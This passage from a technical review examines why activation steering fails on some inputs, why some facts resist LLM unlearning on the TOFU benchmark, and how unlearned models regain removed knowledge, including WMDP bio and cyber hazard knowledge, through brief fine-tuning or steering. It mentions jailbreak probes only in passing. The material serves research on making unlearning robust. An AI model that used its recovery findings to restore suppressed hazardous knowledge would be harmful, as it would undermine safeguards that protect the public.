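Strong inversion was almost as common as strong regular steering in the attention heads, but absent from the layer outputs, where the largest inverted effect, for refusal, was fairly weak. Tan and colleagues and both Braun studies steered layer outputs, so inverted vectors probably do not explain their anti-steerable examples. Reversing the sign helps when a vector is inverted and has the opposite effect on most inputs, but if only a third of inputs are anti-steerable, it makes the other two-thirds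 worse.

Torop and colleagues distinguished inverted from regular vectors with 82% accuracy before the model generated any text. They did this by steering one head and measuring whether later heads responded as if the concept were present or absent. They consider this response a useful sign of inversion rather than its cause.

They then applied the test to inference-time intervention, a method that selects the heads that best detect a concept and pushes them all in the same direction. If some of these vectors are inverted, the pushes partly cancel. Reversing the suspected ones improved steering by 0.9% to 138% in 27 of 30 experiments on open-ended text, and the three exceptions were all in Qwen. These gains are evidence that the inverted vectors affect behavior and that choosing heads by detection alone can weaken an intervention. In some cases, though, a direction that detects a concept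 also controls it. For example, shifting activations along jailbreak probes reduced compliance with harmful requests.

### From single answers to open-ended text

Most of this evidence comes from a model choosing one letter or one word, which makes outcomes easy to measure but favors some explanations. Billa's score and steering effect depend on the same output token, so they may be more closely related than they would be for a behavior spread over a long response. The models are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and both Braun studies use only one model, released in 2023.

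Steering can also shift the logits while damaging the text. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts barely responded at ordinary strengths. It calls these prompts "anti-steerable", although they did not move in the wrong direction. A multiplier of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but often made the responses incoherent or irrelevant.

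Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured two kinds of steering failure in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* They generated 1.4 million steered responses from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using 150 concepts and 50 prompts at many steering strengths. A judge model labeled a response under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if it no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful if it expressed the concept and answered coherently. They excluded prompt-concept pairs that succeeded without steering, since these would have inflated the success rate.

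Only 11% to 23% of the responses succeeded, depending on the model and method. These averages include responses steered at strengths that were clearly too low or too high, so a developer who tuned the strength would do better. As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, but the best range varied greatly between concepts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength changed the outcome from under-steered to over-steered.

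Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were harder to steer than personas or behaviors such as asking a clarifying question. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, mean-difference vectors succeeded on 12% of attempts to steer surface features and on 27% to 30% of attempts to steer personas or behaviors. This is somewhat surprising if a concept is steerable because it aligns with particular output tokens, since an emoji is closer to a single token than a persona is. However, writing entirely in capitals requires a consistent change to many tokens, which a test based on one token does not capture.

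Fan and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome from the first few tokens of each response. They ran the same tokens through the model with and without steering, so that any difference in the activations came from the vector. A classifier trained on these differences and on properties of the steering vector distinguished the three outcomes with an average F1 score of about 0.7 on concepts it had not seen. F1 combines how many cases of an outcome the classifier finds with how often it is right when it predicts that outcome. Some of the classifier's success may come from detecting the steering strength, because the highest strengths usually led to over-steering. Predicting which concepts work at a fixed strength would be a harder test and closer to the comparisons by Braun and Billa.

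## Unlearning: facts that are erased and facts that persist

Like steering, unlearning gives uneven results. One run may erase an author's birthplace but leave their genre almost untouched. To find out why, researchers need to compare facts that the model learned from the same source and in the same way. Otherwise, a fact might persist because it appeared more often in the training data.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning with facts about 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote a profile of each one, with 20 questions and answers about matters such as birthplace, genre, awards and parents' occupations. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors (at most 400 pairs). Because these authors do not exist, the fine-tuning is the model's only source of information about them.

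The benchmark's simplest measure, ROUGE-L recall, is roughly the share of the reference answer's words that the model reproduces in the right order. A model that rephrased the answer could score low without having forgotten it, so Maini and colleagues also compute a truth ratio:

R = average probability of five false answers ÷ probability of a reworded true answer,

with each probability adjusted for length. A ratio well below 1 means that the model still favors the truth. Questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the wider world reveal damage to knowledge that the model should keep.

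### Selecting easy and hard samples

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Understanding Unlearning Difficulty*, propose that how hard a fact is to unlearn depends on the route by which the model computes it. They score each sample's Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD) by comparing it with two reference groups, one easy to unlearn and one hard. On TOFU, they used the 400-sample forget set and the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B.

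They find the reference groups through two nested optimizations. The inner one unlearns a subset of the forget set by minimizing

L_MU = Σ L(retain samples) − Σ wⱼ L(forget sample j),

where *L* is the model's loss on a sample, and *wⱼ* is 1 if the subset includes sample *j* and 0 if not. The outer optimization changes the subset. It looks for samples whose loss is as high as possible after unlearning, which are the easy ones, or as low as possible, which are the hard ones.

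The paper includes a penalty meant to keep each subset small, but its formulas would not do this. The formula for finding easy samples would reward larger subsets, and the one for finding hard samples would give its best score when nothing is selected. The actual procedure must therefore limit the size in some other way. The team repeated the unlearning with five random seeds and kept only the samples selected every time, which excludes samples that were easy or hard by chance in one run.

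### From circuits to a score

A circuit is the set of connections inside a model that matter most for a particular output. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one component, such as an attention head or MLP block, to a later one. This model has more than 380,000 possible edges, too many to patch one at a time. Cheng and colleagues instead estimate each edge's importance with a method called EAP-IG:

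score = Δaᵤ · ∫₀¹ ∂m(x(α)) ÷ ∂aᵥ dα.

Here Δaᵤ is the change in the earlier component's activation when an altered input replaces the original, and *m* is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the answer. The integral averages the gradient at the later component, *aᵥ*, over inputs *x(α)* between the original and the altered input. LOCA uses a similar shortcut but takes the gradient at a single point, where it can be misleadingly small.

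Each circuit becomes a long list of ones and zeros that records which edges it contains. The researchers combine the circuits of the easy samples into one reference circuit and those of the hard samples into another. If *s_E* is a new sample's similarity to the easy reference and *s_H* its similarity to the hard one, then

CUD = (1 − s_E) ÷ [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)].

Suppose all three circuits have 100 edges, and the new sample shares 80 with the easy reference and 60 with the hard one. The cosine similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33, on the easy side of the midpoint. The score depends only on the relative distances, so a sample that shares just 10 edges with each reference, and resembles neither group, scores 0.5, the same as one that shares 90 with each.

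### Swapping the forget set

To test the score, Cheng and colleagues replaced TOFU's default forget set with samples that CUD rated hard or easy, keeping the unlearning settings the same. They used four methods:

- GradDiff minimizes L_MU, the same loss as in the search for reference samples.
- NPO treats the answers to forget as rejected answers, much as DPO does, but without preferred ones.
- SimNPO is a variant of NPO.
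- UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions after adjusting their logits.

Unlearning efficacy is 100 minus the ROUGE score on the forget set, so higher is better. Each cell lists results for the default, hard and easy sets, in that order.

| Method | Unlearning efficacy | Retained knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 43.4 / 33.2 / 50.4 | 78.3 / 73.5 / 78.8 | 77.4 / 76.2 / 77.6 |
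| NPO | 54.0 / 35.7 / 57.9 | 76.2 / 72.8 / 77.5 | 79.9 / 75.5 / 77.6 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 / 47.9 / 67.3 | 56.0 / 55.1 / 56.8 | 80.3 / 77.5 / 80.4 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 / 57.9 / 68.6 | 56.3 / 55.6 / 58.7 | 64.2 / 63.3 / 65.5 |
| Average | 57.8 / 43.7 / 61.1 | 66.7 / 64.3 / 68.0 | 75.5 / 73.1 / 75.3 |

The hard set reduced efficacy under every method, by 14.1 points on average. It also lowered retained knowledge by 0.7 to 4.8 points more than the default set did. The easy set raised efficacy by an average of 3.3 points, but by only 0.3 under UNDIAL. This asymmetry is odd, because the researchers describe the default set as having medium difficulty.

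The choice of method mattered at least as much as the choice of samples. UNDIAL made the model forget more of the hard set than GradDiff did of the easy set. But UNDIAL and SimNPO both reduced retained knowledge by more than 20 points, from 79.3 before unlearning.

The model may have reproduced the hard answers more exactly than the easy ones before unlearning, which would explain part of the gap between the sets. The paper gives only a single starting efficacy of 22.0, so it does not show whether this was the case. ROUGE also does not show whether knowledge is gone or would return after brief retraining.

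The pattern held when the team replaced cosine similarity with two other measures of similarity between circuits. The hard set still lowered efficacy, by 12.8 points with one and 10.6 with the other. In a separate test on movie recommendations, hard samples lowered efficacy by about 20 points and easy ones raised it by 5.5 to 6.9 points.

### Whether the score predicts difficulty

Cheng and colleagues present CUD as a way to estimate difficulty before any unlearning. Once the reference circuits exist, it can do this for a new sample, because the sample's own circuit comes from the original model. But the references come from repeated unlearning runs on the same forget set. The hard set in the test may include samples that already resisted unlearning in those runs, and a sample's circuit will tend to resemble a reference built partly from it. For those samples, the test shows that the difficulty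 is repeatable, not that the score predicted it.

There is some evidence that sample difficulty generalizes across methods. The search used GradDiff's loss, but the samples it led to were also hard for the other three methods. When the search used UNDIAL's loss instead, the new scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the old ones.

A stricter test would take the reference samples from ten of the 20 authors and score the questions about the other ten before unlearning them. Splitting by author matters because the reference samples seem to cluster by author. Nine of the ten most common two-word phrases among the easy samples are authors' names or parts of them. Among the hard samples, "Kalkidan Abera" occurs 20 times and "Hina Ameen" 17 times. A name can occur twice in one sample, but each author has only 20 questions, so a few authors probably account for much of the hard group.

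The researchers cite the variety of these phrases as evidence that wording does not drive the score. But judging by the names, some of the difficulty may depend on which author a question is about rather than on the individual fact. Comparing easy and hard questions about the same author would separate these two effects, just as comparing attempts within one jailbreak method keeps a probe from only recognizing the method. The name Ji-Yeon Park is common in both groups, so such questions probably exist.

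Another score avoids unlearning runs entirely. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, add small random noise to the model's weights and measure how much the probability of a sample changes:

MRD = |average over noise of Σ (Pₜ − Pₜ′) ÷ Pₜ|,

where *Pₜ* is the log-probability of token *t* before the noise and *Pₜ′* is the value after it. MRD stands for Memory Removal Difficulty, but a low value means that a sample is hard to unlearn. If noise changes a one-token answer's log-probability from −2.0 to −2.1, MRD is 0.05. The score tracked the number of updates needed to unlearn a sample, but Feng and colleagues checked this on only ten samples per task.

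MRD's definition requires only the original model, so MRD has a stronger claim than CUD to be a prediction. Cheng and colleagues argue instead that MRD is only meaningful if computed as unlearning proceeds, and that only CUD can score samples beforehand. The two scores correlated at −0.27 on TOFU. It is unclear whether this figure uses MRD itself or a reversed version in which high means hard, so the sign could indicate weak agreement or weak disagreement. Either way, the correlation is too weak for both to be accurate measures of the same difficulty.

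### Shallow and deep pathways

The circuits of the easy and hard samples differed mainly in depth. The table gives the share of samples in each group whose circuit contained a given edge, with layers numbered from 0 to 15.

| Edge | Easy samples | Hard samples |
|---|---|---|
| Input → MLP block 0 | 72.0% | 53.3% |
| MLP block 2 → MLP block 5 | 57.3% | 34.6% |
| MLP block 2 → MLP block 6 | 46.6% | 22.6% |
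| MLP block 6 → MLP block 12 | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| MLP block 9 → output | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| MLP block 6 → attention head in layer 7 | 14.6% | 21.3% |

The ten edges that most favored the easy group all ended by layer 8. Of the ten that most favored the hard group, nine ended in layer 10 or later, or at the output. Easy samples relied more heavily on a few shared edges, while hard samples relied on many rarely used ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that unlearning can remove an easy fact by disrupting a few important connections, while removing a hard fact requires coordinated changes in many places.

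The paper calls these edges unique to one group, but all of them occur in both. Of the ten edges that favor the hard group, the one from block 6 to block 12 has the most lopsided ratio, and it is only 2.3 times as common in hard samples as in easy ones. If easy and hard samples were equally likely, finding that edge would raise the probability that a sample is hard from 50% to about 70%.

Chance could also explain some of the gaps. The percentages fit groups of 75 samples, so the edge to the attention head appeared in about 16 hard samples and 11 easy ones. That difference is too small to support the researchers' claim that hard facts depend on attention in a way that easy ones do not. With hundreds of thousands of edges to compare, the largest differences would look impressive even if they were due to chance. The consistent difference in depth is harder to attribute to chance, although edges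 that share a component are not independent evidence.

### Explanations from the training data

Other researchers argue that facts are harder to erase when they appear more often in training. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested this by training small GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group repeated ten times as often as the others. After gradient ascent on questions about these people, the smallest model answered fewer than 20% correctly for both the frequent and the infrequent group. But when asked to complete the original biographies, it scored about 20 points higher on the frequent group. Because the researchers set the frequency themselves, this is good evidence that repetition makes facts harder to erase. They found the same pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence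 of the Facts*, report that unlearning popular facts often damages related knowledge, while rare facts can be removed with less damage.

Frequency should matter less in TOFU, where every sample appears equally often, but it may still have some influence because several answers about an author can repeat the same fact. The word "genre", for example, occurs 45 times among the hard samples and 28 times among the easy ones.

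Memorization is a related explanation. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives the standard definition for a classifier:

memorization = P(correct | trained with the example) − P(correct | trained without it).

An example that the model gets right 90% of the time with training on it and 20% without has a memorization score of 0.7. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that, for most algorithms, forget sets with higher memorization were harder to unlearn. The score is defined for a single example. If a fact appears in 100 documents, removing one hardly changes what the model knows, so each copy has a low score even though the model has learned the fact well. This may explain an apparent conflict with the results on frequency, where Feng and colleagues found that samples with rare words were easier to unlearn, even though the most memorized examples are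 often unusual ones. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) found that memorization correlated only weakly with unlearning difficulty when the model had seen the data once, but strongly after many repetitions.

### Entanglement with other knowledge

Knowledge may also be hard to remove because it shares representations with knowledge the model should keep. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and allowed biology articles to update only a small set of weights for a share of training that ranged from none to all of it. The longer this restriction lasted, the more the models' representations of biology separated from those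 of other subjects.

They then compared the models at the same level of forgetting. Under two unlearning methods, the ordinary model lost about four times as much on retained subjects as the most separated models did. Under a third, it lost 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error. The training may also have changed other properties of the models, but this comparison is much closer to a causal test than a correlation between existing facts would be. However, it concerns a whole subject and does not explain why two facts about the same author differ.

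*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) challenges the idea that how hard a fact is to unlearn doesn't depend on the method. It examines individual questions about Harry Potter and US senators in four models. Each question gets an entanglement score based on how many people and things it names and how closely these are connected to central figures in the source text. Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring questions more accurately, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33 after a method that trains the model on generic answers. They became negative (−0.14 to −0.25) after gradient ascent with a penalty to protect other knowledge, so more entangled facts tended to be less likely to be retained.

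To test causation, the researchers reworded questions to raise or lower their scores. Under both methods, accuracy moved in the direction the correlations predicted. But rewording changes the prompt rather than how the model stores the fact, and naming another person in a question may just provide a hint. Some results also conflict with the reversal. After gradient ascent, the high-scoring questions chosen for this test had an accuracy of 0.37 before rewording, compared with 0.13 for the low-scoring ones. The study justifies testing CUD on more varied methods, but it doesn't establish that the same facts switch from hard to easy.

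### Whether circuits cause the difficulty

EAP-IG estimates how much an edge contributes to the original answer, not how much it interferes with unlearning. Cheng and colleagues did not intervene on the circuits to see whether hard facts became easier to remove. Deep pathways might make facts resistant to unlearning, or repetition might produce both the deep pathways and the resistance. An experiment like Wybitul and colleagues' could distinguish these explanations by training models to process the same facts through shallower or deeper pathways and then unlearning the facts.

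A simpler check would be to extract the circuits again after unlearning. If the proposed explanation is right, the main edges in the circuits for easy facts should have weakened, while many of those for hard facts should be intact. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a different purpose, using a measure that is 0 when a circuit is unchanged and about 1 when unlearning has dismantled it. On questions about biological hazards, the relevant circuit scored 1.143 and a random circuit 0.743. Unlearning had changed much of the model, so a change in a fact's circuit is weak evidence unless it is compared with the change in a random circuit.

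No independent group appears to have replicated the CUD result. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) relates unlearning difficulty to how smoothly the loss changes along paths between unlearned models, but both researchers also worked on CUD, and they use its easy and hard sets without retesting them. *CURE* (2026), from an overlapping team, uses circuits to guide unlearning in recommendation systems and does not retest the CUD score.

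A replication should also include facts that a model learned during pretraining. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026) found that forgetting was smoother and more stable when the model had first been fine-tuned on the facts to be removed, as in TOFU. Unlearning directly from a pretrained model was unstable and sometimes destroyed other knowledge.

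## Unlearned models that stay unlearned and models that relapse

Even when an unlearning run seems to remove every fact it targeted, relearning (brief fine-tuning) may bring the knowledge back. Researchers can therefore compare whole model checkpoints that stay unlearned with ones that relapse.

### Four outcomes

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used relearning to sort unlearned models into four regimes. They measured accuracy on the forget set and the retain set at three points and calculated two drops for each set:

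drop after unlearning = original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning

drop after relearning = original accuracy − accuracy after relearning

Unlearning is catastrophic if the first drop is large on both sets. It is reversible if the second drop is close to zero on the forget set.

| | Forget-set accuracy returns | Forget-set accuracy stays low |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set mostly intact | Reversible, non-catastrophic: the model had only suppressed the knowledge | Irreversible, non-catastrophic: the goal of unlearning |
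| Retain set badly damaged | Reversible, catastrophic: the model seems ruined but recovers | Irreversible, catastrophic: the model is ruined |

Their main experiments used Yi-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, and a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. The model's original accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. A single unlearning request using gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the forget set, reduced accuracy on that set to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate. Fine-tuning the unlearned models on the forget set for one pass typically brought that accuracy back to between 76% and 79%.

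Some of these recoveries are weak evidence of superficial forgetting. Training on random labels had only lowered the model's accuracy to between 74% and 78%, so there was hardly anything to recover, yet Xu and colleagues cite its return to about 77% as such evidence. Gradient ascent did lower forget-set accuracy, but it lowered retain-set accuracy almost as much, by 11.5 to 16 points.

The results were more pronounced when the team made 100 unlearning requests in a row. The table compares two learning rates for unlearning, one ten times the other. As in the previous section, NPO treats the answers the model should forget as rejected answers.

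| Method | Learning rate | Forget set: unlearned → relearned | Retain set: unlearned → relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Low | 0.4% → 80.5% | 0.7% → 65.3% |
| Random labels | High | 0.0% → 4.3% | 0.0% → 2.8% |
| Gradient ascent | Low | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% |
| Gradient ascent | High | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| NPO | Low | 78.3% → 81.2% | 64.1% → 65.5% |
| NPO | High | 37.8% → 57.0% | 37.9% → 45.6% |

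After unlearning, both random-label models answered almost no questions correctly on either the forget set or the retain set. Relearning fully restored one model, while the other stayed near zero. An accuracy of 0.4% after unlearning therefore does not show that the knowledge is gone. The model that failed to relearn is not a success either, because it had also lost its accuracy on the retain set.

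None of the main experiments produced irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, and relearning on as little as 10% of the forget set restored performance. The team came closer with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy fell to 37.8% and rose only to 46.9% after relearning, while retain-set accuracy fell from 65.5% to 55.9%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is justified because they relearned on part of the retain set instead of the forget set, which they had found restored knowledge more slowly. A loss of almost ten points on the retain set is also large for a supposedly targeted removal.

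### Predicting relapse from internal changes

A relearning test takes time and covers only the fine-tuning that the researchers try, so a measurement that predicted the result would be useful. Xu and colleagues suggest one based on activations. In each layer, they find the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most, then measure how far unlearning has moved the average activation in the plane of those directions. The PCA distance is the mean of these shifts over all layers.

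For gradient ascent with 100 requests, the distance on forget-set inputs was about 133 for the model trained at the high learning rate, which would never recover, and about 10 for the one trained at the low rate, which would. Because both models had collapsed, this comparison shows that the distance can distinguish permanent from temporary damage, but not that it can distinguish erased from suppressed knowledge.

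The WAGLE result suggests that distance alone may not predict relapse. The WAGLE model had a distance of 11.8 and regained little, while a gradient-ascent model with a distance of 11.5 went from 9.1% to 80.0%. The two models relearned from different data, which probably explains much of the difference and also means that a distance threshold from one test can't be applied to another.

Siddiqui and colleagues had proposed a predictor based on weights in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), which studied image classifiers. They argued that unlearning is harder to reverse when it moves the weights farther from their original values. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, reply that what matters is which weights move. Their measure, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), gives each weight two importance scores:

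F = |w| × a_f ÷ a_r

R = |w| × a_r ÷ a_f

Here *w* is the original weight, *a_f* is the typical size of the activation that feeds into it on forget-set text, and *a_r* is the same quantity on retain-set text. (The full formulas add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If *D* lists the squared change to every weight, then

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

Suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first weight's input is 4 on forget-set text and 1 on retain-set text, and the second's is 1 on forget-set text and 4 on retain-set text. The scores are F = (4, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 4). An update that changes only the first weight has a FRAG of about 0.94. An update that also changes the second weight by the same amount moves the model farther, but its FRAG is 0.

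FRAG relies on the fact that the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation feeding into it. If that activation is close to zero on retain-set text, fine-tuning on such text hardly changes the weight, so an edit to it survives. The argument is much weaker if the fine-tuning data include the forget set, because forget-set text activates those inputs again.

### How much the alignment gap explains

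Chen and colleagues tested FRAG on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, using two Llama models with one and three billion parameters. They measured relapse by extraction strength, which is 1 minus the fraction of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word. If it must be given the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25.

They also included a control that Xu and colleagues' main experiments lack, a model that had never trained on the forget set. Without one, researchers can't tell whether fine-tuning on the forget set restored old knowledge or taught it again. On the smaller Llama, fine-tuning on the forget and retain sets together raised the control's score only from 0.064 to 0.071. The same fine-tuning raised the score from 0.105 to 0.742 for a model unlearned with RMU, which pushes activations on forget-set text toward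 random targets. Nearly all of that increase must be recovered knowledge.

The main result covers 30 checkpoints, spanning five unlearning methods, three sizes of forget set and two models. The rank correlation with the amount recovered was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for weight distance. A strongly negative value is good because it means that models with higher scores recovered less. One of the five methods was the team's own, Forget-Retain Pruning, which sets weights to zero if they matter for the forget set but not the retain set. Leaving it out guards against circularity, and the reported correlations were then −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for weight distance.

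The difference between sparse and dense updates accounts for much of this. Forget-Retain Pruning and an earlier method, Selective Pruning, change a small share of the weights by a large amount, while the other three methods change nearly all of them slightly. FRAG, multiplied by 100, ranged from about 0.2 to 5.8 for the 12 pruned checkpoints and from −0.002 to 0.016 for the 18 dense ones. The pruned models also tended to recover less. In the published results, a pruned-or-not label would by itself have a correlation of about −0.64 with recovery.

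The −0.74 correlation reported for FRAG is also doubtful. Recalculating from the paper's scores for individual checkpoints reproduces the −0.10 for distance but gives about −0.3 for FRAG. Many of the FRAG scores are tied after rounding, but even breaking the ties as favorably as possible gives only about −0.4. Among the 18 dense checkpoints, the correlation is about +0.1, so FRAG did not usefully rank them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates dense updates from sparse ones much better than it ranks the dense ones.

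Two checkpoints offer better evidence that location matters. Both come from the smaller Llama with the largest forget set.

| | Selective Pruning | Forget-Retain Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed (share of MLP weights) | 5% | 1% |
| Weight distance | 120.1 | 77.8 |
| Usefulness on retained material | 0.499 | 0.520 |
| Extraction strength after unlearning | 0.131 | 0.107 |
| Increase after fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.069 | 0.041 |

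The second model moved less, forgot more and kept more of its other abilities, yet it recovered less, which distance can't explain. But both methods prune, and this comparison covers only one pair of models trained with one random seed. On the larger Llama, the Selective Pruning model had far higher distance and FRAG scores than the NPO model but recovered more (an average increase of 0.257, compared with 0.198), so neither measure predicted which would.

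Distance also has a more basic weakness, which is that a model can move far while forgetting little. In another control, the team added random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B, which moved the model almost as far as Forget-Retain Pruning did. Its accuracy on questions about cyberattacks fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and relearning did not raise it. Judged by distance and lack of recovery, this model would count as robustly unlearned, but its FRAG was less than a twentieth of the pruned model's.

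### Models with nothing to recover

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found the same problem at both extremes. If an unlearning method does almost nothing, there is no lost knowledge to recover, and if it destroys the model, the model is too damaged to recover what it lost.

The TRIAGE framework uses the squared gradient to measure how strongly each weight affects the model's loss on a given text. It compares this sensitivity before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: the forget set, related material that the model should keep, and unrelated text from Wikipedia. It then assigns the model to one of four classes based on the pattern of changes.

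The table gives an example of each class from Llama-3.1-8B. The forget set came from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The original model correctly answered 69.8% of WMDP's biology questions and 65.7% of questions on unrelated general subjects. Guessing would score about 25%. Relearning used a small sample of the forget set.

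| Class | Where sensitivity changed | Example | Biology accuracy: unlearned → relearned | General accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Hardly anywhere | ATU | 69.8% → 70.5% | 65.7% |
| Partially localized | Most on the forget set | RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Collateral dominant | At least as much on related material | Adaptive-RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 61.4% |
| Globally destructive | About as much, or more, on unrelated text | Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.8% |

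Ranking these models only by how little they recovered would put gradient ascent first and ATU second, even though gradient ascent reduced the model to guessing on every subject and ATU left it practically unchanged. The two methods that removed hazardous knowledge while leaving general ability mostly intact would come last.

Ataee and Triantafillou also report that, among the eight models that had not collapsed, those with a larger change in sensitivity on the forget set tended to recover more (correlation 0.76). This is probably because they had forgotten more in the first place. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, DPO regained only 5.9 percentage points and Adaptive-RMU regained 30.2, but DPO had lost only about 5 points and Adaptive-RMU about 31. All five methods in the two middle classes regained about 95% or more of what they had lost, so none of them was a success to compare with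 the failures.

The classes do not reliably predict relapse on every model. Gradient ascent also destroyed Zephyr-7B, cutting its general accuracy from 60.4% to 26.3%, but relearning restored more than half of the accuracy it had lost on hazardous questions. Zephyr then resembled the collapsed Yi-6B models that recovered. Adaptive-RMU's change to Zephyr counted as partially localized, but the model regained only about one point because it had forgotten little.

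### Starting from the same level of forgetting

Experiments can control for differences in how much models initially forget. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) unlearned hazardous knowledge with several methods and brought the models to about 40% accuracy on WMDP. They then tested how quickly each model recovered, so every model had about the same amount to regain.

They were testing their own method, LOCUS, which has three steps:

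1. Activation patching between hazardous questions and matched harmless ones identifies the parts of the model that most affect its hazardous answers.
2. LOCUS finds the directions in which the activations of the two kinds of question differ, and weakens those that overlap least with directions the model uses for other tasks.
3. Further training raises the error on hazardous questions, but only in a small share of the weights, and avoids changes that would affect retained abilities.

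The other methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference (which also trains on the retain set) and a method that alters internal representations. In the main comparison on Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and gradient ascent lowered it to 39.8%, so the two were nearly equal by the usual test of forgetting.

Das and Roy tried to restore the unlearned knowledge by steering the models' activations and by briefly fine-tuning them on hazardous material. The models differed little under weak steering, but the one unlearned with LOCUS recovered more slowly than the others as the steering became stronger. Late in fine-tuning, its accuracy was still below that of the fastest-recovering models, but it had risen substantially, so LOCUS delayed recovery but did not prevent it.

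Matching the models on initial accuracy rules out the explanation that fits the TRIAGE results, that a model recovered less because it had forgotten less. Collapse is also unlikely to explain the difference. In the main comparison, LOCUS preserved 95.8% of Qwen's performance on other benchmarks, while gradient ascent preserved 87.4%. If damage slowed recovery, the model trained with gradient ascent should have recovered more slowly than the one trained with LOCUS.

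The remaining explanation is some difference in how the methods changed the model. LOCUS edits a small, selected part of the weights, so its advantage fits the view that location matters. But it also differs from the other methods in the directions it edits and in its final training, and comparing complete methods can't show which of these three differences slowed the recovery. In Das and Roy's control for location, intervening on the components they had identified generally lowered WMDP accuracy more than intervening on the same number of random ones. That control tested only initial forgetting, so a natural next step would be a similar one for relearning.

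Matching at 40% also limits the comparison, because guessing scores 25% and these models therefore still had about two-fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing. Some of the recovery may have built on knowledge that the methods never suppressed, and the order could be different among models that start close to 25%.

Chen and colleagues' results include a rough version of the same comparison. On the smaller Llama with the largest forget set, RMU and Forget-Retain Pruning had almost the same extraction strength after unlearning, at 0.056 and 0.062. After fine-tuning on both sets, RMU's score rose by 0.644 and the pruned model's by 0.059. RMU had thus done slightly better on initial forgetting but relapsed about ten times as much. However, pruning also damaged the model more, leaving it with a usefulness score of 0.408, compared with 0.577 for RMU. The team therefore ran another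 comparison that matched usefulness as well, and RMU still recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times as much.

### What the relearning data contain

The choice of fine-tuning data affects which models seem to relapse. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the forget set restored knowledge fastest, while retain-set and unrelated data restored it more slowly. They also cite a 2026 finding by Yang and colleagues that how much knowledge returns after training on apparently harmless data may depend more on the data's syntactic similarity to the forgotten material than on a shared topic. If so, training on sentences structured like the forgotten ones could restore the knowledge even when they are about something else.

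This would complicate relearning tests on TOFU. Its retain set contains the same kinds of question as the forget set, but about different invented authors. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama on the retain set alone raised RMU's average extraction strength from 0.105 to 0.412. Part of this increase could come from the shared format, so the result doesn't establish that any ordinary fine-tuning would undo the unlearning. Repeating the test with the retain-set questions rewritten in a different form would help show how much the format contributes.

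The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. In a separate set of RMU experiments, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models for one pass through different datasets. Extraction strength was 0.038 after the forget set, 0.037 after a reworded version of it, and 0.461 after the forget and retain sets combined. They conclude that access to forgotten examples makes relearning strong, but the forget set was only a tenth of the combined data, so the combined run was also about ten times as long. A mixture with equal amounts of both raised the score only to 0.087. The low scores for the original and reworded forget sets are therefore weak evidence about whether wording matters, because neither run was long enough to restore much.

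### How hard the test pushes

Relearning can also be too weak or too destructive to be informative. Chen and colleagues varied the fine-tuning learning rate but kept the data and the number of passes the same. The table gives extraction strength on the smaller Llama.

| Learning rate of the relearning | Never trained on the forget set | RMU | NPO | Forget-Retain Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relearning | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
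| Lowest | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
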